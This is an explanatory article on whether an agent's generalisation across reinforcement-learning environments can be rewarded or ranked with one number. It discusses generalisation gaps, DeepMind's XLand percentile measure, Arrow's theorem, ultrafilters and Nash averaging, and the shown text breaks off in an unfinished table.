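# Can generalisation across environments be rewarded with a single number?

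## What would it mean to reward an agent for generalising?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, today usually a neural network, learns by trial and error. At each step the agent observes something of its surroundings and picks an action. The surroundings change, and the agent receives a reward, which is a single number. The rule by which it picks actions from its observations is its policy. The surroundings, with the rules by which they change and pay out reward, are the environment, and one run from a starting point to an end is an episode. The sum of rewards over an episode is the return. Most algorithms count later rewards for less, multiplying by a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, once for every step that has passed:

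return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

*A Survey of Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Beck, Vuorio and colleagues, 2023) gives the standard objective as finding the policy with the highest expected return. The objective uses expected return because both the policy's actions and the environment's responses may be random.

For a long time, researchers mostly tested agents in the same environment they had trained in. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) reports that the resulting policies did badly in slightly altered versions of the same task, and often failed when only the random seed for the starting position changed. The remedy is to train and test agents on a family of environments. The usual example is Procgen, a set of video games from OpenAI in which a program builds each level from a numbered seed. The agent trains on a fixed set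 of 200 levels and is tested on levels drawn from the full range of seeds. In medicine, the family might be a population of patients who each react to treatment a little differently, and generalising would mean treating a new patient well.

Environments that researchers keep out of training and use only for testing are held-out environments. The generalisation gap compares the two sets. If R(π, S) stands for the expected return of policy π averaged over a set S of environments, then

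gap(π) = R(π, training environments) − R(π, held-out environments).

*The Principle of Unchanged Optimality in Reinforcement Learning Generalization* (Irpan and Song, 2019) uses nearly the same formula, but replaces the held-out term with the average over the whole family. Both versions subtract one average from another, so both assume that it makes sense to add up returns from different environments.

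An agent can perform badly and still have a small gap between its training and test scores. Suppose one policy averages 0.9 in training and 0.6 on held-out environments, while another averages 0.4 on both. The second policy has no gap, but it is the worse choice for a new environment. Kirk and colleagues point out that a policy acting at random will probably have a gap of about zero. They recommend the gap as a supplement to test performance, useful mainly when someone needs assurance that an agent will do about as well in deployment as it did in training.

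The gap between an agent's scores on training and held-out levels does not show whether the held-out score is better than chance. *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?* (Keshari, 2026) compares trained agents with random play on the same Procgen levels. In the game heist, agents trained for 8 million steps scored 2.88 on held-out levels and random play scored 3.15, a difference within the noise. Longer training raised the score on training levels to 6.94, against 3.54 for random play, but left the held-out score unchanged, so the gap was real even though the held-out score was no better than chance. Even the score in one environment depends on how the agent chooses actions during the test. In another game, miner, the same trained networks scored 5.93 on held-out levels when they drew actions at random from their learned probabilities and 0.60 when they always took the most probable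 action, while random play scored 1.17.

The held-out set can also be flawed. *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) compares models trained on a benchmark's training data with models trained directly on its test data. When the models were trained by reinforcement learning, both groups did almost equally well. The paper attributes this to redundancy in the datasets, meaning the unseen problems were probably too similar to the seen ones.

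### At once, or after some practice

Doing well in a new environment can mean doing well on arrival or after a while. Beck and colleagues give the example of a robot chef in a stranger's kitchen. The layout is new, the pots could be in any cabinet, and the spices may be on a high shelf. We could ask the robot to cook a decent meal straight away, or let it look around first.

Kirk and colleagues study zero-shot generalisation, in which an agent must succeed immediately in the test environments, with no further training there and no data from them beforehand. The agent may still use what it has seen since the episode began, so a robot that opens a cabinet and remembers the contents still meets this definition.

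Meta-reinforcement learning trains agents to adapt. The agent spends several episodes in the same new environment, and the objective adds up the returns from episode K onwards, averaged over environments. With K = 0, every episode counts. With a larger K, the agent can take risks in the early episodes without lowering its score, so the choice of K changes what kind of exploration it learns. Recent usage is much the same, but Grigsby, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) warn in *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* that the name "zero-shot RL" is confusing, because it refers to methods that infer a new objective from a large dataset already labelled with rewards, which zero-shot generalisation forbids.

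Before comparing agents, evaluators have to decide whether to judge them on their first attempt or after several. An agent that explores boldly may score poorly on its first attempt and very well on its fifth, while a cautious agent may do the reverse.

### Three meanings of one phrase

"A reward for generalising" can mean the reward inside an environment, an overall score for a finished agent, or a signal that guides training. Much of the dispute comes from switching between these meanings.

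An ordinary reward is the number an agent receives at each step in its environment. The robot chef, for example, might earn a point for each finished dish. This reward depends only on what happens in the kitchen where the robot is cooking, so it doesn't measure how well the robot would have done in another kitchen.

An overall score belongs to the people judging the agent. An early formal version is in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, which treats utility as something external to the agent that defines the designer's problem. The value of an agent across a set of environments is there a weighted sum,

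V(agent) = Σ p(E) · V(agent, E),

where p(E) is the probability the designer gives to environment E. The agent need not contain any representation of this sum. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022), a paper on the conjecture that maximising summed reward can express any goal, keeps the same two parties apart: a designer has preferences over whole histories, and gives the agent a learning signal meant to reflect them.

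A training signal is any quantity that changes how training proceeds, whether it updates the network directly or indirectly. In *Evolutionary Bilevel Reward Shaping for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the agent learns from a reward in its training environments, while an outer search adjusts that reward using scalar feedback from separate validation environments. The outer search receives no record of the agent's steps in the validation environments, so it cannot compute gradients to train the policy on them directly. The paper reports that, on simulated physics tasks, agents trained this way did as well in unseen test environments as in training, while agents trained with a standard algorithm did much worse in the unseen environments than in training.

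The reward an agent learns from can differ from the overall score it is judged by, and sometimes should. *Where Do Rewards Come From?* (Singh, Lewis and Barto, 2009) demonstrates this most clearly. It put a simulated creature in a grid of 36 squares, with food in one corner and water in another, and changed their locations between environments. The creature's fitness, which is the overall score here, rose by one for every step on which it was not hungry. Drinking did not add to fitness, but a thirsty creature could not eat. The paper tested 3,240 reward functions, letting the creature learn from each over a lifetime of 75,000 steps, and looked for the one that produced the highest average fitness.

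Rewarding the creature only for what fitness measured did poorly. The best reward function gave −0.05 for being hungry and thirsty and −0.01 for being hungry but not thirsty, so it penalised thirst, which fitness ignored. Every reward function that beat the best purely fitness-based one also penalised thirst. If the penalty was too strong, the creature drank often and ate too little.

In one sense this experiment found a reward for generalising. Given a fitness function and a distribution of environments, one can search for the reward that produces the fittest creatures on average. But Singh and colleagues chose the fitness function and the distribution in advance, and the dispute is about whether anyone can make those choices fairly.

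Some familiar inferences look weaker once we distinguish a training reward from an overall score and from an agent's aim. In *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents*, Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues (2021) hold that their criteria for general capability "cannot be encapsulated by a single number", yet their agents learned from an ordinary reward of 1 or 0 at each step. This is consistent because the statement is about an overall score. Similarly, a successful generalist trained on a scalar reward would not prove that a fair overall score exists. Training on a reward also does not by itself make reward the agent's aim. *Reward is not the optimization target*, an essay about a common class of training methods called model-free policy gradients, reserves the term "reward optimizer" for an agent that reliably picks reward without finishing the task over finishing the task without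 reward.

### Ranking agents that are good at different things

Any overall score ranks every pair of agents, allowing for ties. A ranking that covers every pair is called a total order. A partial order is also consistent (if X ranks above Y and Y above Z, then X ranks above Z), but it leaves some pairs unranked.

The least controversial way to compare agents across environments is Pareto dominance, which gives only a partial order. Agent X Pareto-dominates agent Y if X scores at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. We can then accept that X is the better agent without deciding which environments matter more.

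This can settle little, as an example with four imaginary agents shows. Each agent gets a score from 0 to 1 in each of three environments. A, B and C are specialists, each strong in one environment, and D is a generalist.

| Agent | Environment 1 | Environment 2 | Environment 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| B | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| D | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 |

No agent here dominates any other, so Pareto dominance leaves all six pairs unranked. A beats B in environment 1 but loses to B in environment 2. B beats C in environment 2 but loses to C in environment 1. C beats A in environment 3 but loses to A in environment 1. D scores higher than each specialist in that specialist's weakest environment (0.45 against 0.1) and lower in the specialist's strongest (0.45 against 0.9).

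An overall score can still be monotone, meaning that it is higher for one agent than for another whenever the first Pareto-dominates the second. An agent's worst result is not a monotone score, because the agent can improve everywhere else without raising it. Monotonicity is a mild requirement, and it doesn't constrain the ranking of the four agents in this table. None of them dominates another, so the order a monotone score puts them in comes from its formula.

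The difficulty would vanish if a fifth agent scored 0.9 everywhere. Irpan and Song argue that a good benchmark should make such an agent possible in principle, so a single policy should be optimal in all its environments. They show that a benchmark can easily break this rule, for example by varying gravity between environments for a simulated robot that observes only the positions and speeds of its joints. The best movement under weak gravity differs from the best under strong gravity, and a policy that reacts only to the current observation cannot distinguish the two. The policy that is best on average is therefore not the best in each environment. If the robot could observe gravity, or infer it from its own recent movements, one policy could again be best in both. So a conflict like the one in the table may come from the environments, or from how little the agent can find out about them,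 and better agents will resolve only some of these conflicts.

### The claim and its conditions

The claim in dispute is that "do well across many environments" gives only a partial order of agents, while a single number ranks every pair. On this view, somebody has to settle trade-offs such as the one between A and D to turn the partial order into a full ranking, because nothing in the environments settles them.

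Dominance leaves A and D unranked, but a sensible number might still rank them. For a single number to usefully reward generalising, five conditions would have to hold.

1. Scores from different environments must be comparable. Even the zero point is open to argument: Keshari notes that the usual scale for Atari games puts random play at 0 and a human player at 1, whereas Procgen uses fixed constants for each game, and on that scale random play in the game coinrun comes out at −0.34.
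2. The method of combining scores must rank agents consistently, without going round in circles and without contradicting dominance.
3. The overall score must be one that a reward can express, as numbers paid out step by step while the agent is inside a single environment.
4. The people concerned must agree on the weights, meaning which environments count and how much.
5. The signal must be measurable during training, although the environments that matter most are those the agent has not met.

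These conditions can fail in different ways. If no method ranks agents consistently, there is no overall score to use as a reward. If people cannot agree on the weights, there are many overall scores, each of which may be usable, and the problem is choosing one. If the signal cannot be measured, people could agree entirely on what they want and still be unable to train for it.

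## Why is an average score over environments not enough?

The most common way to combine scores from many environments is to average them. *AlphaEval* (2026), a benchmark that tests AI agents on workplace tasks, averages the task scores within each of six occupational domains, then averages the six results. It weights the domains equally on the principle that an agent ready for real use must be competent in all of them. But an agent can get a high average without being competent in every domain. One that scored 0.9 in five domains and 0 in the sixth would average 0.75 and beat an agent that scored 0.74 in all six. Weighting domains equally also gives more weight to tasks in domains that have fewer of them. Human resources has 11 tasks and procurement and operations has 23, so each human resources task counts about twice as much.

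Stooke and colleagues give the fullest argument against averaging. Their team at DeepMind was training agents on a very large family of games and needed a way to tell whether an agent had improved. They start from practical problems of measurement and conclude that no single number can describe general capability. The practical problems are real, but the conclusion holds only in a narrower sense than it first appears to.

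### The XLand games

The family of games, called XLand, is set in a simulated three-dimensional space where players move about and handle coloured objects. Each task has a world (the floors, ramps and starting positions), a game (a goal for every player) and a set of policies that control the other players. Goals combine simple conditions, such as holding the purple sphere, standing near the yellow pyramid or seeing the opponent. In hide and seek, one player's goal is to see the opponent and the other's is to stay out of sight. The agent sees the world from its own position and receives a description of its own goal, but not of anyone else's. It receives a reward of 1 at each step when its goal is met, and 0 otherwise. An episode lasts 900 steps, or two minutes of play.

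Stooke and colleagues calculate that 200 basic conditions can produce more than 10³⁷ different two-player games when each goal has three alternative ways to succeed, with three conditions in each. They wanted an agent that was capable across the whole space of games, but no agent could play them all, and there is no natural list of the ones that matter.

### Units, rare failures and impossible tasks

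The standard objective would be the agent's expected return, averaged over tasks. Every game in XLand gives one point per successful step, but the best possible total varies widely between games. A player whose goal is to be near a sphere can collect more points if it starts beside the sphere and stands still than if it first has to find it. Stooke and colleagues note that the best achievable returns of two tasks can differ by orders of magnitude, so a plain average overemphasises the tasks with large returns.

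The four imaginary agents from the previous section show how much this can matter. Suppose the best achievable totals in the three environments are 1,000, 10 and 1.

| Agent | Environment 1 (best 1,000) | Environment 2 (best 10) | Environment 3 (best 1) | Raw total | Average after rescaling to 0–1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 900 | 5 | 0.1 | 905.1 | 0.5 |
| B | 100 | 9 | 0.5 | 109.5 | 0.5 |
| C | 500 | 1 | 0.9 | 501.9 | 0.5 |
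| D | 450 | 4.5 | 0.45 | 454.95 | 0.45 |

A has by far the highest raw total, but only because it is strong in the environment with the largest scoring scale. If environment 1 were scored out of 1 and environment 3 out of 1,000, C would come first with 901.5 and A last with 105.9, even though no agent's play had changed.

Normalisation, which here means dividing each score by the best achievable score in that environment, removes this effect. A, B and C then tie at 0.5, with D just behind at 0.45. This is a clear improvement, but it requires knowing the best achievable scores, and nobody knew them in XLand.

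Even with perfect normalisation, an average can lose important information. Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues (2018), in *Re-evaluating Evaluation*, give an exact condition for when it loses none: every score must equal the agent's average skill minus the environment's average difficulty. Under that condition, a more skilled agent leads by the same margin in every environment, so Pareto dominance ranks all the agents and the choice of weights doesn't affect the ranking. The scores in the table are very far from meeting this condition, since A and B have the same average but differ by 0.8 in environment 1.

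Stooke and colleagues were most concerned that an average hides rare failures. An agent that scores 0.9 in 990 of 1,000 environments and 0 in the other ten averages 0.891, which is higher than the average of an agent that scores 0.89 everywhere and never fails. If we knew how often each environment would come up in use, we might accept the ten failures in exchange for a slightly better score elsewhere. We don't know this for XLand, so the ten environments could be a tiny part of what the agent later meets or most of it.

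One response is to judge an agent by its worst environment. Its average over the same environments can never be lower than that score, however they are weighted. But if one task is impossible, every agent's worst score is zero. XLand's test set had this problem. No agent ever earned a reward in a few percent of the tasks, so ranking the agents by their worst score would have left them all tied. Some of these tasks required the agent to make its opponent hold an object, others to put the opponent on a particular floor, and in one a rare physics bug had placed an object out of reach. Stooke and colleagues judged all of them to be impossible even for a human.

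### Fifty-one numbers in place of one

Stooke and colleagues concede that general capability has no strict definition, but offer three criteria for it. An agent should fail catastrophically on as few tasks as possible and be competent on as many as possible, and broad ability is preferable to narrow competence. They write that these criteria "cannot be encapsulated by a single number" because they "do not define a total order".

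The desiderata leave some pairs of agents unranked. Suppose one agent fails completely on 1% of tasks and is competent on 50%, while another fails completely on 5% and is competent on 90%. The desiderata don't specify how many extra failures to accept for the second agent's extra competence.

Their substitute for the average takes several steps.

1. For each game, work out what return the agent can count on. This is its expected return, averaged over worlds, against whichever known opponents and opposing goals are worst for it.
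2. Estimate the best achievable return for that game. The optimal policy is unknown, so the team used the best mixture of the agents trained so far, where a mixture picks one of several agents at random for each episode. The resulting value is a Nash equilibrium value, meaning that neither side could do better by changing its own mixture alone.
3. Divide the agent's return by this estimate to get a normalised score.
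4. Sort the agent's normalised scores from lowest to highest and read off the value at every whole percentile from the 0th to the 50th. This gives 51 numbers.
5. Call agent X better than agent Y only if X is at least as high at all 51 percentiles and higher at one or more.

The last step applies Pareto dominance to score percentiles rather than to individual environments. The 0th percentile is the agent's lowest score and the 50th is its median. The first percentile with a score above zero shows the share of tasks on which the agent earns any reward, which the paper calls participation. Comparing agents only up to the median favours broad ability. An agent that is perfect on 40% of tasks and scores nothing on the rest has a zero at every percentile from the 0th to the 50th, so any agent with a positive median that is no worse at the lower percentiles counts as better.

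In the example, A, B and C have the same scores, 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, in different orders. Their percentiles are therefore identical, and they are equal under XLand's rule. D has a higher minimum than they do (0.45 against 0.1) but a lower median (0.45 against 0.5). If we interpolate linearly between the known scores, D is ahead from the 0th to the 43rd percentile and behind from the 44th to the 50th, so under the rule it is neither better nor worse than the other three.

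The percentiles show broad weakness better than the average does, but they do not avoid the problem of weights. Dominance over environments left A, B and C unranked, whereas the percentile rule ranks them equal because it counts a score of 0.9 the same in every environment. DeepMind's *Generally capable agents emerge from open-ended play* (2021), a summary of the study for a wider audience, objects that averaging would treat all tasks as equally interesting, and the same objection applies to the percentiles.

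Duplicating tasks can change an average score. Balduzzi and colleagues warn that two hundred tasks that look different may all exercise the same skill, which an average then counts two hundred times. Suppose we include environment 1 twice in the example. A's average rises from 0.5 to 0.6 and B's falls to 0.4. B's sorted scores become 0.1, 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, so its median drops to 0.3. D, which was not comparable with B before the duplication, is now ahead of it at all 51 percentiles. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* proposes Nash averaging, which is unaffected by duplicate tasks, but *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) cautions that this method may assess agents on just a few tasks.

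Stooke and colleagues chose their test set carefully. They grouped games by how competitive and how evenly balanced they were, then drew equal numbers from each group, with equal numbers of simple and complicated goals. This gave them 1,678 pairings of a world and a game, each played with seven different co-players, for a total of 11,746 tasks. The design seems sensible, but it still reflects a decision about how much each kind of game should count, and a different decision could have changed which agents dominated which.

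Normalising by the best known agents also means that a comparison between two agents can depend on a third, because the reference improves as training goes on. Suppose a new agent scores 2,000 in environment 1, twice the previous best. Every other agent's normalised score there halves. A now has 0.45, 0.5 and 0.1, and D has 0.225, 0.45 and 0.45. Their medians are equal at 0.45 and D has the higher minimum, so D now ranks above A under the rule, even though neither agent has changed. The team saw the moving reference as a benefit because it makes the measure more demanding as agents improve.

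Some failures can fail to show up in the percentiles. In the formal definition, the score for a game is an average over worlds, so an agent may fail in a few unusual worlds and still score well on the game. Also, with 11,746 tasks, each percentile spans about 117 of them, so an agent could begin to fail on several dozen more tasks without much change in its 51 numbers.

### How the measure guided training

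Each agent learned by ordinary reinforcement learning from the game rewards on its own current training tasks. At a higher level, the percentiles helped determine which tasks an agent trained on and which agents survived.

Most randomly chosen XLand tasks are too easy or too hard to teach a particular agent much. The system therefore generated candidate tasks and filtered them by comparing the agent with a control policy that chose its actions at random. Both played ten episodes of each candidate task. The system kept a task if the agent rarely scored very high but usually beat the control by some margin, and if the control did badly. In one example setting from the paper, the agent had to beat the control by at least 2 points in all ten episodes. As the agent improved, different tasks passed the filter.

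The thresholds in the filter also changed during training. A population of agents trained side by side, each with its own thresholds, and the system periodically tested them on separate validation tasks. If one agent dominated another, the weaker one received a copy of the stronger one's network and thresholds, with small random changes to the thresholds. The percentile measure therefore affected which tasks later agents would see, but agents never received it as a reward.

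The team repeated the process for five generations. The best agent of each generation was a teacher for the next, whose agents learned partly by imitating it during the first 4 billion steps. That agent also joined the pool of opponents and helped set the new reference for normalisation.

In the first two generations, the agents earned a point whenever their goal changed from unsatisfied to satisfied or back again. To keep earning points after succeeding, they had to undo their success and start over, which encouraged them to explore. Selection in these generations favoured the agents that earned some reward on the most tasks. From the third generation on, the agents trained on the ordinary game reward instead and were selected by the dominance test.

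According to DeepMind, each agent in the final generation trained for 200 billion steps on 3.4 million different tasks drawn from about 700,000 games and 4,000 worlds. Stooke and colleagues report the following results on the held-out test tasks, where normalised scores use the same reference for all generations.

| Measure | After generation 2 | After generation 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks with any reward | 91% | 95% |
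| Normalised score at the 10th percentile | 23% | 82% |
| Median normalised score | 79% | 112% |

A median above 100% means the final agent beat the reference mixture on at least half of the tasks. The 5% of tasks on which it still earned no reward were impossible. The biggest gain came at the 10th percentile, among tasks on which the earlier agent had been weak. The average alone would not have shown where the agent had improved.

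The team also wrote 42 tasks by hand, including versions of capture the flag and king of the hill, and kept them all out of training. The final agent's average return on these tasks was 585. No agent can earn more than 900, so this is at least 65% of the best possible return. But the task-by-task list shows that the agent never earned any reward on six of the 42. For instance, it could not lead a co-player to a chosen floor, even when the co-player's policy was to follow it. It also failed one of the tasks with a wide gap in the floor. These failures can't be seen in the average of 585, which illustrates the paper's own criticism of averages.

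The agent could learn at least one of the six tasks with more training. After 100 million further steps on the easier following task, which took about 30 minutes of computing, it earned reward consistently. Across the hand-written tasks on which the team tried this extra training, the agent's score rose from 39% to 77% of the 900-point ceiling. An agent trained from scratch for the same time reached 9%.

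These are strong results for agents meeting new games, but weaker evidence for the percentile measure itself. Removing the filter on training tasks lowered the score at the 10th percentile by about 65%. Replacing population-based selection with a simple sweep over eight agents lowered the best agent's score by about 20%. The choice of training tasks seems to have mattered more than the selection method. Neither comparison shows whether the dominance test worked better than selection by one number would have, because the sweep removed the copying and changing of agents along with the test.

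### Respecting an order and reproducing it

Whether one number can represent general capability depends on what we require of the number. A monotone score meets the weaker requirement, which is that if agent X is better than agent Y, X gets the higher number. Two unranked agents may come in either order.

Adding up the 51 percentiles gives such a number for XLand's rule. If X is at least as high as Y at every percentile and higher at one or more, X's sum must be higher. Any weighted sum with positive weights also works. For Pareto dominance over the environments themselves, the sum of normalised environment scores works. The percentile sum does not always work there, because it leaves out the top half of the scores. For example, A could improve from 0.9 to 1 in environment 1 without any change in its first 51 percentiles.

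The stronger requirement is that the number reproduce the order exactly, so that X has a higher number than Y if and only if X is better than Y. No number can do this, as the example shows. A and D are not comparable, so neither can have the higher number, and their numbers must be equal. Suppose an agent A′ scores 0.01 more than A in every environment. Its minimum is 0.11 and its median is 0.51, so it is not comparable with D either, and its number must also equal D's. A and A′ must therefore have the same number. But A′ is better than A at every percentile, so its number must be higher, which is a contradiction.

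A single number can avoid ranking one agent above another only by giving them equal scores. If A ties with D and D ties with A′, then A must also tie with A′. In a partial order, however, A can rank above A′ even if neither is ranked against D. Stooke and colleagues are therefore right if "encapsulated" means that a single number should reproduce the whole partial order, including which pairs it leaves unranked. They are wrong if it means that any single-number score must conflict with the desiderata as their own percentile rule interprets them.

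This considerably weakens the original claim. To reward progress, we only need a number that goes up whenever an agent clearly improves, not one that reproduces the gaps, and there are infinitely many such numbers. If an agent has the highest achievable percentile sum, no other achievable agent is better under XLand's rule, because a better agent would have a higher sum.

The claim holds only in a weaker form, that the choice between these numbers can change which agent ranks higher. With only three environments, an agent's minimum and median determine all 51 of its percentiles, so we can give the minimum a weight w and the median the weight 1 − w. A then scores 0.5 − 0.4w, and D scores 0.45 whatever the weight. D scores higher if w is greater than 1/8, and A does if w is smaller. Summing the percentiles amounts to weighting the two equally, and gives D 22.95 against 15.3 for A. With a weight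 of only 0.1 on the minimum, A wins by 0.46 to 0.45. Both weightings follow the rule, but they rank A and D differently because the rule leaves that comparison open.

A dominance test allows one agent to replace another only if no percentile gets worse. The sum would allow D to replace A even though the median would fall from 0.5 to 0.45, and someone who cares about the median might reasonably object. But requiring dominance also rules out some changes that most people would welcome, such as one that greatly raises the worst scores but slightly lowers the median.

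In some cases, no single number can meet even the weaker demand. Stooke and colleagues state that their desiderata do not define a total order, and they cite *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues, 2019), which is mainly about these cases. In rock-paper-scissors, paper beats rock, scissors beat paper and rock beats scissors. A number that respected these results would have to be higher for each move than for the move it beats, which is impossible because the results form a circle. The paper concludes that such games have no clear fixed objective, since improving against one opponent can mean getting worse against another. XLand includes competitive games, so agents that play each other directly may well form circles of this kind. The percentile comparison cannot produce them as long as the reference stays fixed, because dominance gives a partial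 order, which never contains a circle. The citation therefore supports a stronger conclusion than the percentile rule can justify.

In practice, the team relied on single numbers at several points. The reward inside each game was a single number, as was the measure that decided which agents to copy in the first two generations. Later, the dominance test used only the 10th, 20th and 50th percentiles, not all 51. An agent could replace another if it was at least as good on all three and their sum was more than 1% higher. If several pairs qualified, the system took the pair with the largest ratio between the sums. At the end of each of these later generations, the team chose the agent with the highest 10th percentile as the next teacher. In the example, the dominance test would keep both A and D, but D would become the teacher because its 10th percentile is 0.45, compared with 0.18 for A.

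That final choice also fits poorly with the first desideratum, because the score at the 10th percentile does not depend on how low the scores below it are. An agent that did modestly on its worst tasks could have the same 10th percentile as one that failed them completely, and neither the dominance test nor the choice of teacher would have distinguished the two. Participation still rose from 91% to 95%, so this did no visible harm here.

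*Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023), a later study that also used XLand, dealt with these problems more simply. It too treats total rewards as incomparable between tasks, and normalises them by the results of an agent with extra training on the test tasks. But it then summarises performance on 1,000 held-out tasks with one percentile, usually the 20th. A 20th percentile of 0.5 means that the agent scored at least 0.5 on 80% of the tasks, but it might have scored nothing on the rest.

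## Can any rule rank agents consistently across environments?

Averages and percentile rules both assume that a score of 0.9 means the same in every environment. A more cautious evaluator could use only the order of the agents within each environment. Ranking agents then becomes an election, with environments as the voters and agents as the candidates. The running example has these three ballots:

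| | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Environment 1 | A | C | D | B |
| Environment 2 | B | A | D | C |
| Environment 3 | C | B | D | A |

The obvious rule, ranking one agent above another if it scores higher in more environments, produces a cycle here. B beats A (in environments 2 and 3), A beats C (in 1 and 2), and C beats B (in 1 and 3), so any ranking of these three agents contradicts at least one majority. D loses to each of the others in two of the three environments, although it is the only agent that never does very badly.

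The French mathematician Condorcet described such cycles in 1785, and they also occur in test results for language models. *Beyond Arrow* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from the formal logic questions of MMLU, a test that covers 57 subjects. The voters in this example are metrics, not environments. GPT-4 beat Qwen1.5 on accuracy and length of output, Qwen1.5 beat GPT-3.5 on accuracy and speed, and GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4 on speed and length of output. A search of all combinations of three accuracy and efficiency metrics found cycles in 51 of the 57 subjects.

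### Arrow's theorem

Perhaps a cleverer rule than majority voting would avoid the problem. In 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that there is a limit to what any such rule can do. If there are at least three agents and a finite number of environments (two or more), no rule that works from rankings alone can meet all of these conditions:

1. It accepts every possible combination of rankings.
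2. It always produces a total order of the agents, possibly with ties.
3. If X ranks above Y in every environment, X ranks above Y overall.
4. The overall order of X and Y depends only on how those two are ordered in each environment, and not on where any third agent stands. This is known as the independence of irrelevant alternatives.
5. No single environment is a dictator, meaning that its order always becomes the overall order wherever it puts one agent strictly above another.

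Independence is the most demanding condition. A familiar rule that breaks it is the Borda count, which gives each agent one point for every agent it beats in an environment. In the example, A, B and C have 5 points each and D has 3. If we remove C, B leads A by 4 points to 3, although neither agent's results have changed.

The cycle is the easiest place to see why the theorem holds. A group of environments is decisive if X ranks above Y overall whenever X ranks above Y in all of them. Suppose environments 1 and 2 are decisive together. A ranks above C in both, so A must rank above C overall, and only B's position remains to be decided.

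- If B ranks above C overall, the result follows environment 2 against the other two, because C is above B in both of them.
- If B does not rank above C, then A must rank above B, since A is already above C. The result then follows environment 1 against the other two, because B is above A in both of them.

Either way, the overall ranking of some pair of agents follows one environment against all the others. By independence, this happens whenever the environments split the same way on that pair, and a few similar steps extend the result to every pair and every split. The same reasoning shows that any decisive group of two or more environments contains a smaller decisive group. All the environments together are decisive by condition 3, so we can keep shrinking the group until one environment is left, and that environment is a dictator.

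A dictator, meaning a single environment that decides the whole ranking, would defeat the purpose of testing generalisation. Alexander (2019) shows this for deterministic agents and environments in *Intelligence via ultrafilters*. For any agent and any one environment, there is a second agent that ignores everything it observes and replays the list of actions the first agent takes there. Both earn the same total reward, so a ranking based on that environment alone would count them as equally intelligent.

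### Infinitely many environments

The proof depends on the shrinking coming to an end. With infinitely many environments it may never end, and Alexander uses this to define a comparison of agents without a dictator. Each environment in an infinite list counts as a vote for the agent that earns more total reward there, regardless of the margin. Alexander argues that the margin means little because every environment has a counterpart that is identical except that all its rewards are 10,000 times larger.

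What remains is to say which groups of environments are large enough to win the vote. Alexander and Pedersen (2021), in *Representation and Invariance in Reinforcement Learning*, call such a group a majority and set four requirements:

- The empty group is not a majority.
- A majority stays a majority if more environments join it.
- If a group is not a majority, the environments outside it are.
- The overlap of two majorities is also a majority.

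A collection of groups that meets all four requirements is called an ultrafilter. An ordinary majority among an odd number of voters meets the first three but not the fourth, which prevents cycles. In the example, environments 2 and 3 put B above A, and environments 1 and 2 put A above C. Only environment 2 belongs to both groups, so it would have to count as a majority by itself for us to conclude that B is above C.

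With finitely many environments, repeatedly taking overlaps of majorities always leads to a single environment, which is then a dictator. With infinitely many, there are ultrafilters, called free, in which no single environment is a majority. Alexander relies on a 1972 theorem by the economists Alan Kirman and Dieter Sondermann, which shows that the rules meeting the unanimity and independence conditions correspond to ultrafilters, and that the rules without a dictator correspond to the free ones.

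This escapes Arrow's theorem mathematically, but it is of little use for rewarding generalisation. Nobody can write down a free ultrafilter, because every proof that one exists is non-constructive. Suppose X wins in all the even-numbered environments and Y in all the odd-numbered ones. The rule must rank one above the other, but the four requirements don't determine which, so choosing an ultrafilter implicitly chooses which environments count.

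The requirements also imply that no finite group of environments can be a majority under a free ultrafilter. If X wins in the first million environments and Y wins in all the others, Y is the better agent. So no finite amount of testing could settle a comparison.

Alexander also proves a more surprising consequence. If an agent follows X when its first observation is an even number and Y when it is odd, it always ties with X or with Y. Suppose X succeeds in exactly the environments that begin with an even number, and Y in the rest. The combined agent succeeds everywhere, so a measure of general ability should surely distinguish it from both specialists, but it still ties with one of them.

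### Using the scores themselves

The standard way around Arrow's theorem is to use more information than the rankings contain. Averaging scores works for any combination of scores, produces a total order, respects unanimity and has no dictator. It also compares two agents without using a third agent's scores, and breaks Arrow's independence condition only because that condition lets a rule use only the order. If A's score in environment 1 fell from 0.9 to 0.6, A would still come first there, but its average would drop from 0.5 to 0.4 and B would overtake it. This reversal is sensible if the scores are meaningful.

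Arrow's theorem therefore rules out a fair overall score only when the score is based on rankings alone. To get one, we must be able to compare scores from different environments. The economist John Harsanyi later gave conditions under which such a score has to be a weighted sum.

In *Vote'n'Rank*, Rofin, Mikhailov and colleagues (2022) point out that adding up scores assumes a common scale, which is a strong assumption if one score measures accuracy and another computing cost. They also question whether a good result on one task should make up for a bad result on another.

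How comparable the scores must be depends on the rule. Averaging requires the same unit in every environment, but not the same zero point. If we add 0.5 to every agent's score in environment 3, all the averages rise by the same amount, so the ranking doesn't change. Ranking agents by their worst score requires the same zero point as well. The same change raises A's worst score from 0.1 to 0.5, putting it above D's, which is still 0.45.

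XLand's method of rescaling scores by the best agents known so far also breaks the independence condition, because adding a new agent can change the order of two existing ones.

### Nash averaging

Nash averaging, which Balduzzi and colleagues designed to remove the effect of duplicate environments, is based on a game between two players. One player chooses an agent and the other chooses an environment. The first wants the agent to score high in that environment, and the second wants it to score low. Both may choose at random, with any probabilities they like.

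In the running example, the second player's best plan is to choose each environment with probability 1/3. Against this plan, A, B and C each have an expected score of 0.5, and D has 0.45. These expected scores are the agents' Nash averages. The first player's best plan is to choose A, B and C with probability 1/3 each, which gives an expected score of 0.5 in every environment. Neither player can do better by changing only their own plan, so the two plans form a Nash equilibrium. If a game has several equilibria, the method uses the one that spreads the probabilities most evenly.

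Including environment 1 twice changes the plain averages, as before, but not the Nash averages, because the two copies split the original probability of 1/3.

| Agent | Plain average | Plain average with environment 1 twice | Nash average in both cases |
|---|---|---|---|
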